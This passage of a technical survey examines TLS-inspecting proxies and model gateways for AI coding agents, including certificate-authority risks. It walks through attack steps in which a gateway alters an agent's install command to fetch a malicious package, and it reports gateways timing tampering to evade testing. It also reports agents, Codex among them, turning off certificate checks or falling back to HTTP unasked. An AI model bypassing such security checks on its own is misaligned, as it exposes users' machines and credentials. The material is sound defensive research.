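Designers have two main reasons to decrypt traffic. The first is to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a system that judges a coding agent's actions before they happen, notes that installing a package and sending data to an attacker look alike at the operating-system level, since each is a connection to some address on port 443. Its proxy therefore judges every request by its method, URL and body. The second reason is to inject credentials, because a proxy cannot add a key to a request it cannot read.

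The table compares four current products, based on Docker's *Architecture* and *Troubleshooting*, OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, GitHub's *SSL Bump*, and Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*.

| Proxy | Decrypts | Tunnels unread |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | HTTPS from programs set up to use the proxy | HTTPS from other programs, and connections on a bypass path |
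| OpenAI's Codex network proxy | Nothing by default; optionally, HTTPS in read-only mode and to chosen hosts | Other HTTPS to allowed hosts |
| GitHub's agentic workflow firewall | Nothing by default; HTTPS if the SSL Bump option is on | HTTPS to allowed domains, by default |
| iron-proxy, used by Nous Research's Hermes Agent | HTTPS to every allowed host | Nothing; it refuses all other hosts |

By default, tools behind OpenAI's and GitHub's proxies still check servers for themselves, but most tools behind Docker's and Nous Research's do not.

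Docker runs each agent in a small virtual machine and puts the proxy outside it. In a demonstration by Collabnix, curl inside a sandbox connects over TLS to a text-sharing site but receives a certificate from the proxy. A program that does not know about the proxy, such as one in a container the agent started, connects through a tunnel instead, so it checks the server's certificate itself but receives no injected credentials. Docker's older page *Network policies* describes decryption as the default and notes that the filter does not inspect content, so injecting credentials was probably a large part of the reason for decrypting traffic.

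If a company's network also inspects HTTPS, traffic from an agent in a Docker sandbox can pass through two decrypting proxies in a row. Curl, running in the sandbox, checks a certificate from Docker's proxy. Docker's proxy receives a certificate from the company's proxy, and only the company's proxy receives the real server's certificate.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a network proxy that can decrypt HTTPS traffic. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the proxy and decryption as separate settings, both off by default. The proxy's read-only mode permits only requests that fetch data. The proxy cannot distinguish these from uploads inside an encrypted connection, so this mode blocks HTTPS unless decryption is on. Administrators can also write rules for particular hosts, for example to replace the agent's credentials with others. Vaughan's *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* dates these rules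 to 20 May 2026.

GitHub advises against decryption for "untrusted code or AI agents", a surprising restriction for a firewall designed to contain agents. A longer version of GitHub's document explains that malicious code in the agent's container could extract the key that signs the proxy's certificates. Yet one of the example commands runs an AI agent, GitHub Copilot, with decryption turned on. The developer zekker6, who maintains a small open-source sandbox, is worried about agents whose actions nobody can see, and instead recommends decryption to anyone who wants to monitor a coding agent.

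Nous Research's setup goes furthest by making Python programs and curl in the sandbox trust only the proxy's certificate authority, instead of the usual list of authorities. As a useful side effect, connections that bypass the proxy fail because these programs reject the server's real certificate. Node.js programs keep the usual list by default, so Nous Research adds a setting that covers most but not all of them.

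Decryption is also spreading to hosted services. Cloudflare (2026) announced that it now intercepts HTTPS from its sandboxes, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox.

### Whether the proxies check certificates worse

The older studies compared proxies with browsers, which check certificates more strictly than most command-line tools do. Most of these tools never required proof that a certificate appears in public logs, for example, so an agent that uses them loses fewer protections behind a proxy. Broadcom's *Git commands fail with certificate errors when WSS agent is enabled* describes an exception, in which git on Windows tries to check whether a certificate has been revoked and fails because an inspecting proxy has replaced the certificate with its own.

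Software outside the browser also has a poor record of validating certificates. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The most dangerous code in the world*, found certificate validation "completely broken" in many security-critical programs and libraries. These included Amazon's EC2 Java library, every cloud client based on it, and the Amazon and PayPal software kits that online shops used to send payment details. Edge (2012), summarising the paper for the Linux news site LWN, wrote that the underlying cryptographic code was mostly fine but its programming interfaces were so badly designed that developers commonly misused them.

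In curl's library, for example, the option for checking the server's name took three values. Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, explained that some programmers had treated it as an on/off switch. Their "on" setting selected the middle value, which did not confirm that the certificate belonged to the right site.

Much of this has improved. The next release of curl rejected the misleading value, and Python's standard library began to verify certificates by default in 2014. But programmers can still override good defaults. *Okara* (2026), which uses AI models to find broken certificate checks in Android apps, sorts the errors into categories that would have been familiar in 2012, such as validation code with an empty body and code that catches the error from a bad certificate and continues anyway.

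This history weakens the analogy, because a proxy that checks certificates properly improves the security of a client that does not. The same effect appeared in the older studies when a modern proxy sat in front of an outdated browser.

The newer proxies also have better components. OpenAI's proxy uses rustls, a TLS library that does not implement RC4, DES or any version of TLS before 1.2, so it cannot repeat the worst cipher failures of the 2010s. OpenAI's stated reason for choosing rustls is to avoid conflicts between other libraries, not security. Iron-proxy is written in Go, whose standard TLS library verifies servers unless a programmer turns this off. GitHub's firewall uses Squid, a much older web proxy. Squid can check certificates too, but its wiki includes an example setting, with the comment "very dangerous!", that accepts a certificate for the wrong domain.

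A proxy that uses a good library can still be insecure if it is badly configured. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a guide from a company that sells access controls, shows how to keep a real API key away from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer gives the agent a dummy key and runs mitmproxy, a popular open-source interception tool, to swap in the real one. But the guide's command includes, without explanation, an option that stops mitmproxy from verifying servers' certificates. An attacker on the network between the proxy and Anthropic could then pose as Anthropic and collect the real key over a connection that Claude Code would normally have refused.

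This is the 2017 failure in a new setting, but this example comes from one guide, and nobody has counted how many developers follow it. The product documents don't help much in judging how common such failures are, because they describe in detail how an agent's tools come to trust the proxy but say little about which checks the proxy makes on the server.

### Whether anyone would notice

A person whose browser sits behind a faulty proxy gets no warning, but may still notice that a page looks wrong or open the certificate's details. An agent has fewer chances to notice a problem, because its model receives only the content or error that curl returns, not the certificate, and often no person is reading along. If the proxy detects a forged certificate, it can only close the connection or send back an error, and the model then determines what the agent does next.

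When a certificate check fails, a browser usually lets the user click past the warning, while command-line tools such as curl and git stop. But an agent with a shell can rerun the command with the check turned off.

### When a tool rejects the proxy's certificate

Inspection gives agents many occasions to do this, because it creates certificate errors that would not otherwise happen. A single machine can have several root stores, and the proxy's certificate authority has to be in each one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing an authority in the system's store and the stores of particular programming languages, then configuring the common package managers to use it. Applications with their own stores needed further work, and programs that pin a server's certificate could not work through the proxy. According to Vaughan, Java and Electron programs often need separate configuration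 behind Codex's proxy. Docker notes that containers an agent builds inside its sandbox do not inherit the sandbox's certificates.

A proxy can block connections completely if the system doesn't trust its certificate. Issue 4041 in GitHub's gh-aw-mcpg project concerns a proxy that controls what information an agent can get from GitHub. The developer lpcox (2026) added it in March because some GitHub commands bypassed the project's existing gateway. The proxy used its own certificate, which was missing from the system's root store, so git could not connect and all 18 projects in a test suite failed to clone.

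Security measures can also interfere with each other. GitLab's bug report *Duo Workflow git hardening* describes how the company had blocked its agent from using git's global settings file. On servers with a private certificate authority, GitLab's software used that file to record which authority to trust, so cloning stopped working.

The proper fix is to add the missing certificate, as all the fixes proposed in issue 4041 do in some form. Turning off verification is quicker, and agents can choose to do it without being told to.

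*Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice* (Nußer, 2026) tests how Codex reacts to a certificate that it should refuse. Nußer, who works for the security company HvS-Consulting, configured Codex to execute commands without approval. He controlled the network, let traffic to OpenAI through, and answered all other HTTPS connections with a self-signed certificate. When he asked Codex for a weather forecast, it disabled curl's certificate check and ran a program from his server that gave him control of the machine.

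With git, Codex correctly suspected that someone was intercepting the connection, but still proposed turning off verification. It also ignored a changed server key when connecting over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. OpenAI reproduced the problem. Codex has since started using OpenAI's own search tool for weather forecasts, but Nußer reports that it still tends to ignore certificate errors when it uses curl. He does not report how often this happened, and he tested only one agent.

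Other agents have found different ways around certificate errors. In a user's report on Docker's forum, *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a documentation tool rejects the proxy's certificate and the agent tries a web search instead, which is harmless. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that got the same kind of error and switched its package downloads to unencrypted HTTP without being told to. The lab's monitor could still read the traffic, but TLS no longer protected the downloads from tampering.

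An agent has little information to distinguish a harmless certificate error from an attack. Docker gives "self-signed certificate in certificate chain" as an example of the error that appears when a company's certificate is missing, and an attacker's certificate can produce nearly the same message. Where inspection is badly set up, nearly all such errors will be harmless, so ignoring them will usually seem to work.

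The harm from turning off curl's certificate check depends on what else checks the server. If all traffic goes through a decrypting proxy on the same machine, and the proxy verifies servers properly, turning off curl's check does little harm, since curl would have trusted the proxy anyway. Such a proxy would have stopped Nußer's attack by refusing his certificate before curl received anything. A proxy that only tunnels traffic would not have stopped it. Turning off the check is also dangerous if the agent writes the setting into a project file, because the project may later run somewhere with no proxy.

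It is not clear how common this is. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) has a category for it, "transport security weakening", which covers disabled certificate checks, a fallback to HTTP after HTTPS fails, and text that recommends bypassing TLS checks. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked for a related problem in 711,923 file changes made by agents. Among the 9,659 changes that touched release or build automation, it found none that removed a signature check or stopped one from blocking a release. A wider search for command arguments that switch off verification found two real cases, both of which told Python's package installer to trust a host without a valid certificate. This suggests that agents rarely save such settings in shared code. But file changes do not include commands that an agent runs in a shell without saving them, as Codex did in Nußer's test.

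### Flaws in the inspection tools

An inspection tool can also have bugs unrelated to how it checks certificates. Two tools popular with developers had serious bugs of this kind in 2025.

The mitmproxy flaw, CVE-2025-23217, was in mitmweb, the version with a web interface for viewing decrypted traffic. By default, only programs on the same machine were supposed to reach the interface. But the proxy also ran on that machine and would relay requests to the interface, so anyone allowed to use the proxy could reach it too. This exposed the recorded traffic and could let an attacker run code. An agent behind mitmweb is allowed to use the proxy, so an attacker who controlled the agent would have had the access needed to exploit the flaw. Formal's guide uses mitmweb, and its example keeps the real API key in a script on the same machine. Version 11.1.2 fixed the flaw.

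The second flaw, CVE-2025-49596, affected MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The inspector has a web page and a local proxy that starts the tool under test and passes messages to it. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not require authentication, so senders other than the inspector's web page could tell it to start programs. An attacker could use this to take over the computer of a developer who was running the inspector.

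Neither flaw involved TLS, so a proxy could pass every test in the 2017 study and still have one like them.

### A test of agent proxies

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the 2017 product tests with proxies for AI agents. The experiment would not be difficult, and it would show whether these proxies check certificates worse than the tools whose traffic they intercept.

The badssl.com test that US-CERT recommended already provides the basic method. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a program that runs a similar test automatically in a browser, and notes that an inspecting proxy may replace the bad certificate with one that the browser trusts. This replacement complicates a test of the browser, but it is the fault to look for when testing an agent's proxy.

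The main change would be the baseline, which would be how each tool behaves without a proxy. A researcher would connect curl, git, Python, Node.js and the common package managers to a test server directly, then through each proxy with decryption on. The server would present certificates that are expired, self-signed, issued for the wrong domain, signed with outdated hash functions, or signed by an issuer with no authority to sign. A proxy would fail if a tool that refuses a certificate directly accepts the connection through the proxy. The researcher would also count cases where the proxy refuses a certificate the tool would have accepted, and record which TLS versions and ciphers the proxy offers the server.

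The test should cover published setup guides as well as default settings, given what Formal's guide recommends. It should also cover chains of two proxies and repeat the checks just after start-up, when Kaspersky's antivirus failed in 2015.

A second part would put an agent behind the proxy and give it an ordinary task that requires connecting to a server with a bad certificate. Over many runs, the researcher would count how often the agent reports the error, finds another source or turns verification off. These rates are missing from Nußer's test. Comparing decrypting proxies with tunnels would also show how often the proxy prevented harm.

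Package registries could gather further evidence from live traffic. Python's package installer includes the version of its OpenSSL library in every request, so a registry could compare that version with the TLS handshake it receives, much as Durumeric and colleagues did with browsers.

If the proxies refuse everything that the tools refuse on their own, the central finding of 2017 does not apply to agents. The remaining arguments against decryption would be that the proxies can have bugs and that they hold keys and readable traffic.

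## The risk in certificate authorities installed for inspection

A decrypting proxy depends on the private key of the certificate authority (CA) that its clients trust. Anyone who obtains that key can sign a certificate for any website, and every client with the CA's root certificate in its store will normally accept it. This is true even if the proxy checks servers perfectly. Repairing the proxy after a theft doesn't disable the stolen key, which keeps working until the root certificate expires or someone removes it from every client.

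### What else an attacker needs

To read traffic, an attacker who has the key must also get between the client and the server while they are setting up the connection, because the key signs certificates and cannot decrypt a recording of an ordinary modern TLS connection. For a laptop, getting between them can be as simple as running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, the example in Security Affairs' *Dell puts users at risk with dangerous eDellRoot root certificate*. A compromised router or a false DNS answer can also put the attacker in that position.

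A sandboxed agent is harder to reach if its proxy runs on the same machine, because their connection never leaves it. An attacker then needs access to the host, or perhaps to a neighbouring container. Nous Research warns that an attacker who steals the CA key and redirects traffic can defeat the protection its proxy offers. The attacker would initially receive only the sandbox's substitute tokens, but could also read the agent's prompts and forge the model's replies, which determine what the agent does next.

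### Superfish, eDellRoot, PrivDog and Trustwave

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops with VisualDiscovery, a program from the company Superfish that inserted advertisements into web pages. To do this on encrypted pages, it installed a root certificate and ran an intercepting proxy on the laptop. The proxy had to sign certificates as the user browsed, so the root certificate's private key had to be on the laptop too.

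According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, every affected laptop had the same key. The key's password was "komodia", the name of the company that made the interception software, and researchers cracked it in under an hour. Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could use it against all the others. More than 750,000 people in the US bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and over half of them got the version that intercepted HTTPS.

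A researcher had told Lenovo about problems with HTTPS in September 2014. Lenovo started installing a version without interception that December, but it did not update the laptops it had already sold or stop shipping the old version until February 2015. Uninstalling the program left the root certificate in place. Some customers reported bank fraud within months of buying their laptops, although the complaint does not trace any of it to the key.

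Other programs used the same interception software. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists 12 affected companies, including makers of parental controls, in *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015). The keys seemed to differ between applications, but each application used one key for all its users. According to Team Poppyseed's *TLS Interception and SSL Inspection*, Komodia eventually fixed this by creating a unique certificate for each installation.

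Dell repeated the mistake in August 2015, six months after the Superfish news. Its remote support software installed a root certificate called eDellRoot together with the private key, and DShield's *Superfish 2.0* reported that all systems apparently had the same key. Dell's software was not an inspection product, but the root was still dangerous. CERT/CC's *Dell Foundation Services installs root certificate and private key (eDellRoot)* (2015) explains that an attacker could use the key to impersonate websites and to sign software and email. If a user deleted the certificate, the support software could install it again.

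PrivDog, a program that replaced advertisements, created a different CA on each computer but did not validate servers' certificates, so an attacker didn't need to steal a key. CERT/CC's *Adtrustmedia PrivDog fails to validate SSL certificates* (2015) notes that the toolkit behind PrivDog's proxy could validate certificates, but PrivDog did not use this feature. Separate keys would have prevented the worst of the Superfish problem, but they did not protect against this flaw.

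The 2012 Trustwave case involved a public CA that browsers trusted by default. Trustwave had issued a subordinate CA certificate to a company, which allowed the company's data-loss-prevention system to sign certificates for any website on Trustwave's authority. A private inspection CA endangers only the machines where it is installed, but almost any browser would have accepted these certificates.

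Trustwave revoked the certificate and defended its precautions in a statement that LevelBlue now publishes under its own name. The certificate's key was in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. The module also generated the private keys for the replacement certificates and kept each one only for the length of a connection. In the Mozilla discussion *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, a Trustwave representative added that the company had audited the site to make sure nobody could take the module to another network. Critics replied that the customer could leave the module where it was and route other traffic through it.

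Mozilla did not remove Trustwave's root, but according to eWeek's *Mozilla Warning Certificate Authorities About Issuing MITM SSL Certs*, it drafted a warning that no CA under a root in its program could be used for interception, even on a closed network.

### Why key pinning did not help

Key pinning can protect a site against misuse of a public CA such as Trustwave's, but Chrome and other browsers skip it for private roots. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* justifies this by arguing that whoever runs the proxy already controls any computer that trusts its root. That argument is reasonable for a company's IT department, but it fails once a key leaks. Strangers who did not control the laptops could extract Superfish's key, and the exception for private roots helped them impersonate even pinned sites.

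One Firefox user complained to Mozilla that a private root installed for a few internal services could override pins for the rest of the web. The pinning standard permits this behaviour but does not require it. However, strict pinning would make the browser reject the overseer's proxy as well as the attacker's.

Pinning has also become less common. Chromium no longer lets websites set their own pins and keeps only a small built-in list (Stark, 2022, *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*). Chrome doesn't require certificates from private roots to appear in public logs, so a forged certificate may leave no public record.

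### One CA for all agents, or one for each

Many companies already have a certificate authority (CA) for inspecting employees' traffic, and the simplest way to inspect agents' traffic is to install the same root certificate in every sandbox. The alternative is to give each sandbox its own CA, as Cloudflare did in April 2026.

In Cloudflare's design, a process outside the sandbox holds the CA's private key, and only the certificate goes into the sandbox. The process decrypts the agent's HTTPS requests and passes each one to a Worker, a small program written by the customer that can log, change or block the request. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) states that such processes never share keys with each other.

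Other systems make different choices. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a similar design from a maker of tools for Kubernetes, a system for running containers.

| System | What shares a CA | Where the private key is | How long the CA lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research's proxy | All sandboxes on a host | A file on the host | Ten years, unless someone replaces it by hand |
| GitHub's agent firewall | One session | A file that the proxy can read | One day |
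| Lens | One sandbox | Memory only | Until the sandbox exits |
| Cloudflare | One sandbox | A process outside the sandbox | Short-lived, no period given |

Suppose a company runs 500 sandboxes that all trust one CA, and an attacker copies the CA's private key from a backup. All 500 sandboxes will accept the attacker's certificates, as will later ones with the same root. If the company takes 30 days to notice and replace the CA, the exposure is 500 × 30 × 24 = 360,000 sandbox-hours. If each sandbox instead has its own CA and both last eight hours, a stolen key exposes one sandbox for at most eight hours. The attacker would have to steal 1,500 keys a day to keep all 500 sandboxes exposed.

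The benefit is smaller if every key is equally easy to steal. Suppose there are 500 sandboxes and each key, shared or separate, has a 1% chance of being stolen. The expected number of exposed sandboxes is five in both designs. With a shared key, there is a 99% chance that no sandbox is exposed and a 1% chance that all 500 are. With separate keys, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is exposed, but a chance well under 1% that more than a dozen are. Separate keys therefore make a mass exposure very unlikely but don't lower the average. Giving keys short lifetimes and keeping them off the disk both lower the average, because an attacker has less time to steal a key and use it.

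### Where separate CAs fall short

These figures assume that thefts are independent, which is false if one process creates all 500 CAs. An attacker who controls that process can copy each key as it is created. The risk is greater if all the sandboxes trust a parent CA that signed the 500, because an attacker with only the parent's key could impersonate any site to all of them. Cloudflare's separate processes avoid a shared key, but they presumably run the same code, so one flaw could affect them all. An attacker who takes over a Worker that serves all the sandboxes doesn't need any CA key, because the Worker receives decrypted requests and can hold the real credentials.

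Separate CAs also protect only the connection between a sandbox and its own proxy. If the sandbox proxies send their traffic through a corporate inspection proxy, they must all trust the company's CA, and the theft of its key again exposes all 500 sandboxes. This can be worse than an attack inside the sandbox, because a sandbox proxy that injects credentials has already replaced the substitute tokens with real ones, and an attacker who poses as the code host will receive the real access token. The company can avoid this by exempting the sandbox proxies from corporate inspection, if it is willing to rely on their logs.

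Copying a sandbox can also undo the separation. Cloudflare creates the CA file when a sandbox starts, and the software then tries to make common tools trust it. If a developer saves an image of a running sandbox and starts 500 copies from it, the old root may remain in every copy's root store, even if each copy also gets a new CA. The old root is harmless if its private key no longer exists, but a key stolen while the first sandbox was running may work against all 500 copies. An image that also contains the private key would repeat Dell's mistake. Whoever builds the image should first remove old inspection roots from the system's store and from those of individual programs.

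### Other ways to limit the damage

Name constraints restrict a CA to certain domains or exclude others. If an agent needs only the code host and a package registry, its inspection CA can be limited to those two, so no one could use a stolen key to impersonate a bank. The NSA's 2019 guidance, as PKI Solutions quotes it, recommends constraints that stop an inspection CA from impersonating the company's own services. It also recommends limiting the CA to certificates for web servers, which would have prevented an attacker from signing software with a key like Dell's.

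Name constraints work only if the client enforces them. The blogger robalexdev found that Chrome on Linux ignored name constraints in roots that users had imported, although other browsers and Chrome on other systems enforced them. The standard permits clients to ignore constraints in a root, but Chrome's developers planned to change the behaviour in the next release. Microsoft has made enforcement compulsory in Edge since version 128. A company would also need to test whether curl, git and the other tools its agents use enforce the constraints. Even when enforced, constraints don't protect the permitted domains, which may be the ones an attacker wants most. They are also less useful for an agent that browses the open web, since the inspection CA has to cover nearly every site.

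Storing the CA key in hardware prevents an attacker from copying it, but an attacker who controls the proxy can use the hardware to sign certificates. If the attacker can choose the public keys in those certificates, the certificates will remain usable elsewhere until they expire. Trustwave's module prevented this by generating the certificates' private keys itself. According to PKI Solutions, many inspection appliances can't use such a module and keep the CA key in software.

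An expiry date limits how long a stolen key is useful, and is more dependable than revocation. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an attacker on the local network can block an online revocation check, and recommends short-lived certificates instead. But Chrome's 398-day maximum lifetime for website certificates applies only to those from public CAs, so the proxy's operator has to set a limit for private CAs. Even GitHub's one-day limit leaves enough time to attack a running agent. GitHub also warns that forcibly stopping its firewall may prevent cleanup after a session.

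Finally, a company can keep separate root stores for agents and staff. GitHub's firewall adds its CA only to the agent container's store, not the host's. A key stolen from such a firewall can't be used to intercept traffic from an employee's laptop on hotel Wi-Fi. Agent images also have to leave out the staff inspection root, because including it exposes every agent to the theft of the staff key. Developers often run agents on their own laptops, outside any sandbox, where the agent's tools generally use the same system root store as the developer's other programs.

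## Gateways that can read and rewrite an agent's traffic

A model gateway passes on the model's replies, including the commands the agent will run next. Anyone who can change a reply there can run commands with the agent's permissions. Someone who changes a web page on its way through an egress proxy only changes what the model reads, and still has to get the model to act on it. (An egress proxy that also decrypts the agent's connection to the model is as dangerous as a gateway.)

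Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested two attacks on a benchmark of agent tasks with five models. Planting instructions in the prompt redirected the agent in 42.6% of tasks, and altering the model's reply did so in 89.1%. They caution that the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection has to persuade the model and altering its reply does not.

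A gateway also needs no private certificate authority. The developer replaces the provider's address in the agent's settings with the gateway's. The agent's TLS checks succeed because the gateway has a valid certificate for its own name, and the gateway then opens a second connection to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that prompts, tool results, credentials and replies exist as plaintext inside the gateway. Research papers often call these services routers. Developers use them because one address and one key give access to many models, sometimes at a discount or in countries that the providers don't serve.

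### How an altered command reaches the developer's machine

Suppose the agent working on issue 412 needs to install a common software package.

1. The agent program sends its list of messages to the gateway, which forwards it to the provider.
2. The model replies with a request to run an install command in the shell.
3. The gateway changes one letter of the package's name. The attacker has already published a malicious package under the altered name in the same public registry.
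4. The agent program checks that the reply has the right format, which it does, and starts the shell.
5. The installer connects to the real registry, verifies its certificate and downloads the package. The package's code then runs with the developer's permissions.
6. The agent program sends the installer's output back through the gateway, which can restore the original name before the model sees it.

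An egress proxy that allows only the code host and the registry would let this download through. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on research into these attacks, adds that the package can stay in the machine's cache after the developer stops using the gateway. The provider's log would contain the original command, while a sensor in the operating system would record the altered one. An overseer with both records could find the difference, but only after the package had run.

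### What researchers found at public gateways

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested public gateways for such tampering. They bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They planted secrets in their requests, then checked whether the replies contained altered commands and whether anyone later used the secrets.

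Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code. Seventeen touched the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two used triggers to avoid detection. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one began altering commands only after 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions that ran commands without asking the user. A tester who stopped at 49 requests would have missed the first, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample.

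The figure for credentials is harder to interpret because a request can pass through several gateways in a row, and each can read all of it. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any of these gateways, or an intruder in one of the gateways' systems, could have leaked a key that the researchers sent to the first.

Liu and colleagues also ran two experiments on how honest gateways become exposed. They leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens of model output. They then set up weakly configured decoy proxies on 20 domains. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Other services started routing their customers' traffic through the decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens. The researchers could see 99 credentials in this traffic, across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those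 sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so one altered reply would have been enough to take over the machine.

The developers in those sessions probably didn't know the decoys existed. A client has only the first gateway's address and cannot detect where that gateway forwards its requests.

### The harm from reading alone

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a later and much larger test, which looked for signs that someone was reading the traffic without altering it. The industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, with unique links and AWS keys planted in them. The keys belonged to empty accounts, so any use of one meant that someone had read the prompt.

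*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Some of the requests stolen from the other two companies carried a "zero data retention" setting, which asks the host not to keep them but cannot stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

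Many of these requests went through OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, some of them as a precaution. The research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, but its customers had also been trusting the providers to which it sent their requests.

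A security monitor caused one of the leaks. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the incidents, reports that a monitoring system at the model developer MiniMax copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into a security log, then automatically opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. Opening a private link can disclose it to others or trigger an action, so even a monitor that never alters a request can have side effects. MiniMax has since turned the system off on the affected routes.

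### Whether agents or developers notice

Liu and colleagues counted gateways that tamper, but did not measure how often agents carry out the altered commands. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested this in July with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded normal runs on three bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the model's replies through a gateway that inserted one malicious action per run. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, one for each pairing of 400 malicious actions with the three tasks.

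The gateway altered replies in four ways. It replaced the whole reply, added an action to it, rewrote the explanation to match the added action, or regenerated the reply with the same model so that the action blended in. No agent blocked any of the malicious actions.

More restrictive settings did not help. Claude Code's plan mode enforces its read-only rule through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a command inserted after the model has replied. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but they sent those requests through the same gateway. The study excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands, so it doesn't measure what an attentive user would catch. It also ran each combination of task and action only once. Even so, a zero across four agents and ten permission settings is strong evidence that the agents' built-in controls do not address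 this threat.

The attack also left few signs in the agents' results. Fu and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Tests can also miss tampering. Luo and colleagues altered patches that agents wrote for 12 bugs in Django, a web framework. The altered patches failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs, compared with 10.5% without tampering, and 51.7% passed the public tests that a developer would rely on. These are separate totals, so the share that passed the public tests despite a security flaw is at most 51.7%. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

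The paper's conclusion that such tampering cannot be caught afterwards is too strong. In some of its experimental runs, the gateway used the expected model to polish the altered text, and a statistical test of whether the replies came from that model still flagged 54.2% of those runs. But few developers run such tests, and a flag does not show which command was altered.

### Defences on the agent's side

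Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks high-risk commands unless they meet fixed rules, and a detector for unusual commands. Fu and colleagues tested a list of permitted domains and packages, and a second model that reviews each command over a direct connection to its provider. The table combines both groups' results with the figures for the first two defences in *The Cost of Proxies*.

| Defence | Study | Malicious actions stopped | Effect on harmless actions |
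|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | Liu and colleagues | All samples of code and package injection | 1% blocked |
| Anomaly detector | Liu and colleagues | 89% of code injections | 6.7% flagged |
| List of permitted domains and packages | Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of all blocked actions were harmless |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39–64% | 9–53% of all blocked actions were harmless |

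The gate's perfect score applies only to attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who hosts the malicious file on a permitted domain, or has already placed it on the machine, can bypass the gate every time. The permitted list in the later study did much worse, probably because the attacks were more varied. Nearly a third of them created or edited files, and a source file can contain a security flaw without mentioning any domain or package.

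False alarms may also lead a developer to turn the detector off. If an agent runs 500 harmless commands a day, the detector blocks five of them at a 1% error rate and flags about 34 at a 6.7% rate.

Liu and colleagues' third defence was an append-only log of every command the agent receives. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The log helps investigators after an attack but does not prevent one. None of these defences protects a credential in a prompt, because the gateway reads the prompt before there is a reply to inspect. The only protection on the agent's side is to keep the credential out of the prompt.

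### Why the agent cannot recognise a substituted reply

All the defences in the table check whether a command looks dangerous, because the agent cannot check where the command came from. TLS authenticates the gateway to the agent and the provider to the gateway, but nothing verifies that the reply the agent receives is the one the model produced, so the agent cannot tell a well-formed substitute from a genuine reply.

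Digital signatures would solve this. The provider would sign each reply with a private key, and the agent would verify the signature with the matching public key. Email providers already do something similar with DKIM, which lets a recipient detect whether a relay has changed a message.

No model provider appears to sign replies in a form that the client can check. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, found that two of the four vendors it examined sign parts of their replies. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and some tool calls. But these signatures are meant for the provider's own servers, which check them when the client sends the signed material back in its next request. A gateway could alter a command before it reaches the agent and restore the original in the next request, so the provider's check would still succeed.

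Luo and colleagues built sign-c, a system that would let the client check whether a gateway has altered a tool call. A service in front of the model signs the name and arguments of each call, and a small program on the developer's machine verifies the signature before the agent acts. The signature ignores spacing and the order of fields, because legitimate gateways often change these. The developer's program is configured in advance with the routes that should carry signatures, so a gateway cannot avoid the check by removing one. In tests, the system rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The researchers ran the signing service themselves, so providers would still have to adopt it.

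If only replies were signed, a gateway could still alter a request so that the model produced a harmful command, which the provider would then sign. Altering requests redirected the agent in 98.9% of benchmark tasks, more than altering replies did. Sign-c therefore signs requests as well and ties each reply to its request.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) found a similar problem when agents passed signed lists of requirements to one another. When an attacker corrupted a list before it was signed, one model's rate of unsafe results rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, even though every signature was valid.

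Signing also has to allow for gateways that change replies for good reasons, such as removing personal data. *AEX* (2026) proposes that trusted intermediaries sign a record of each change they make, so the client can trace the final text back to the original. The client would still have to decide which intermediaries to trust.

### What carries over to an employer's gateway

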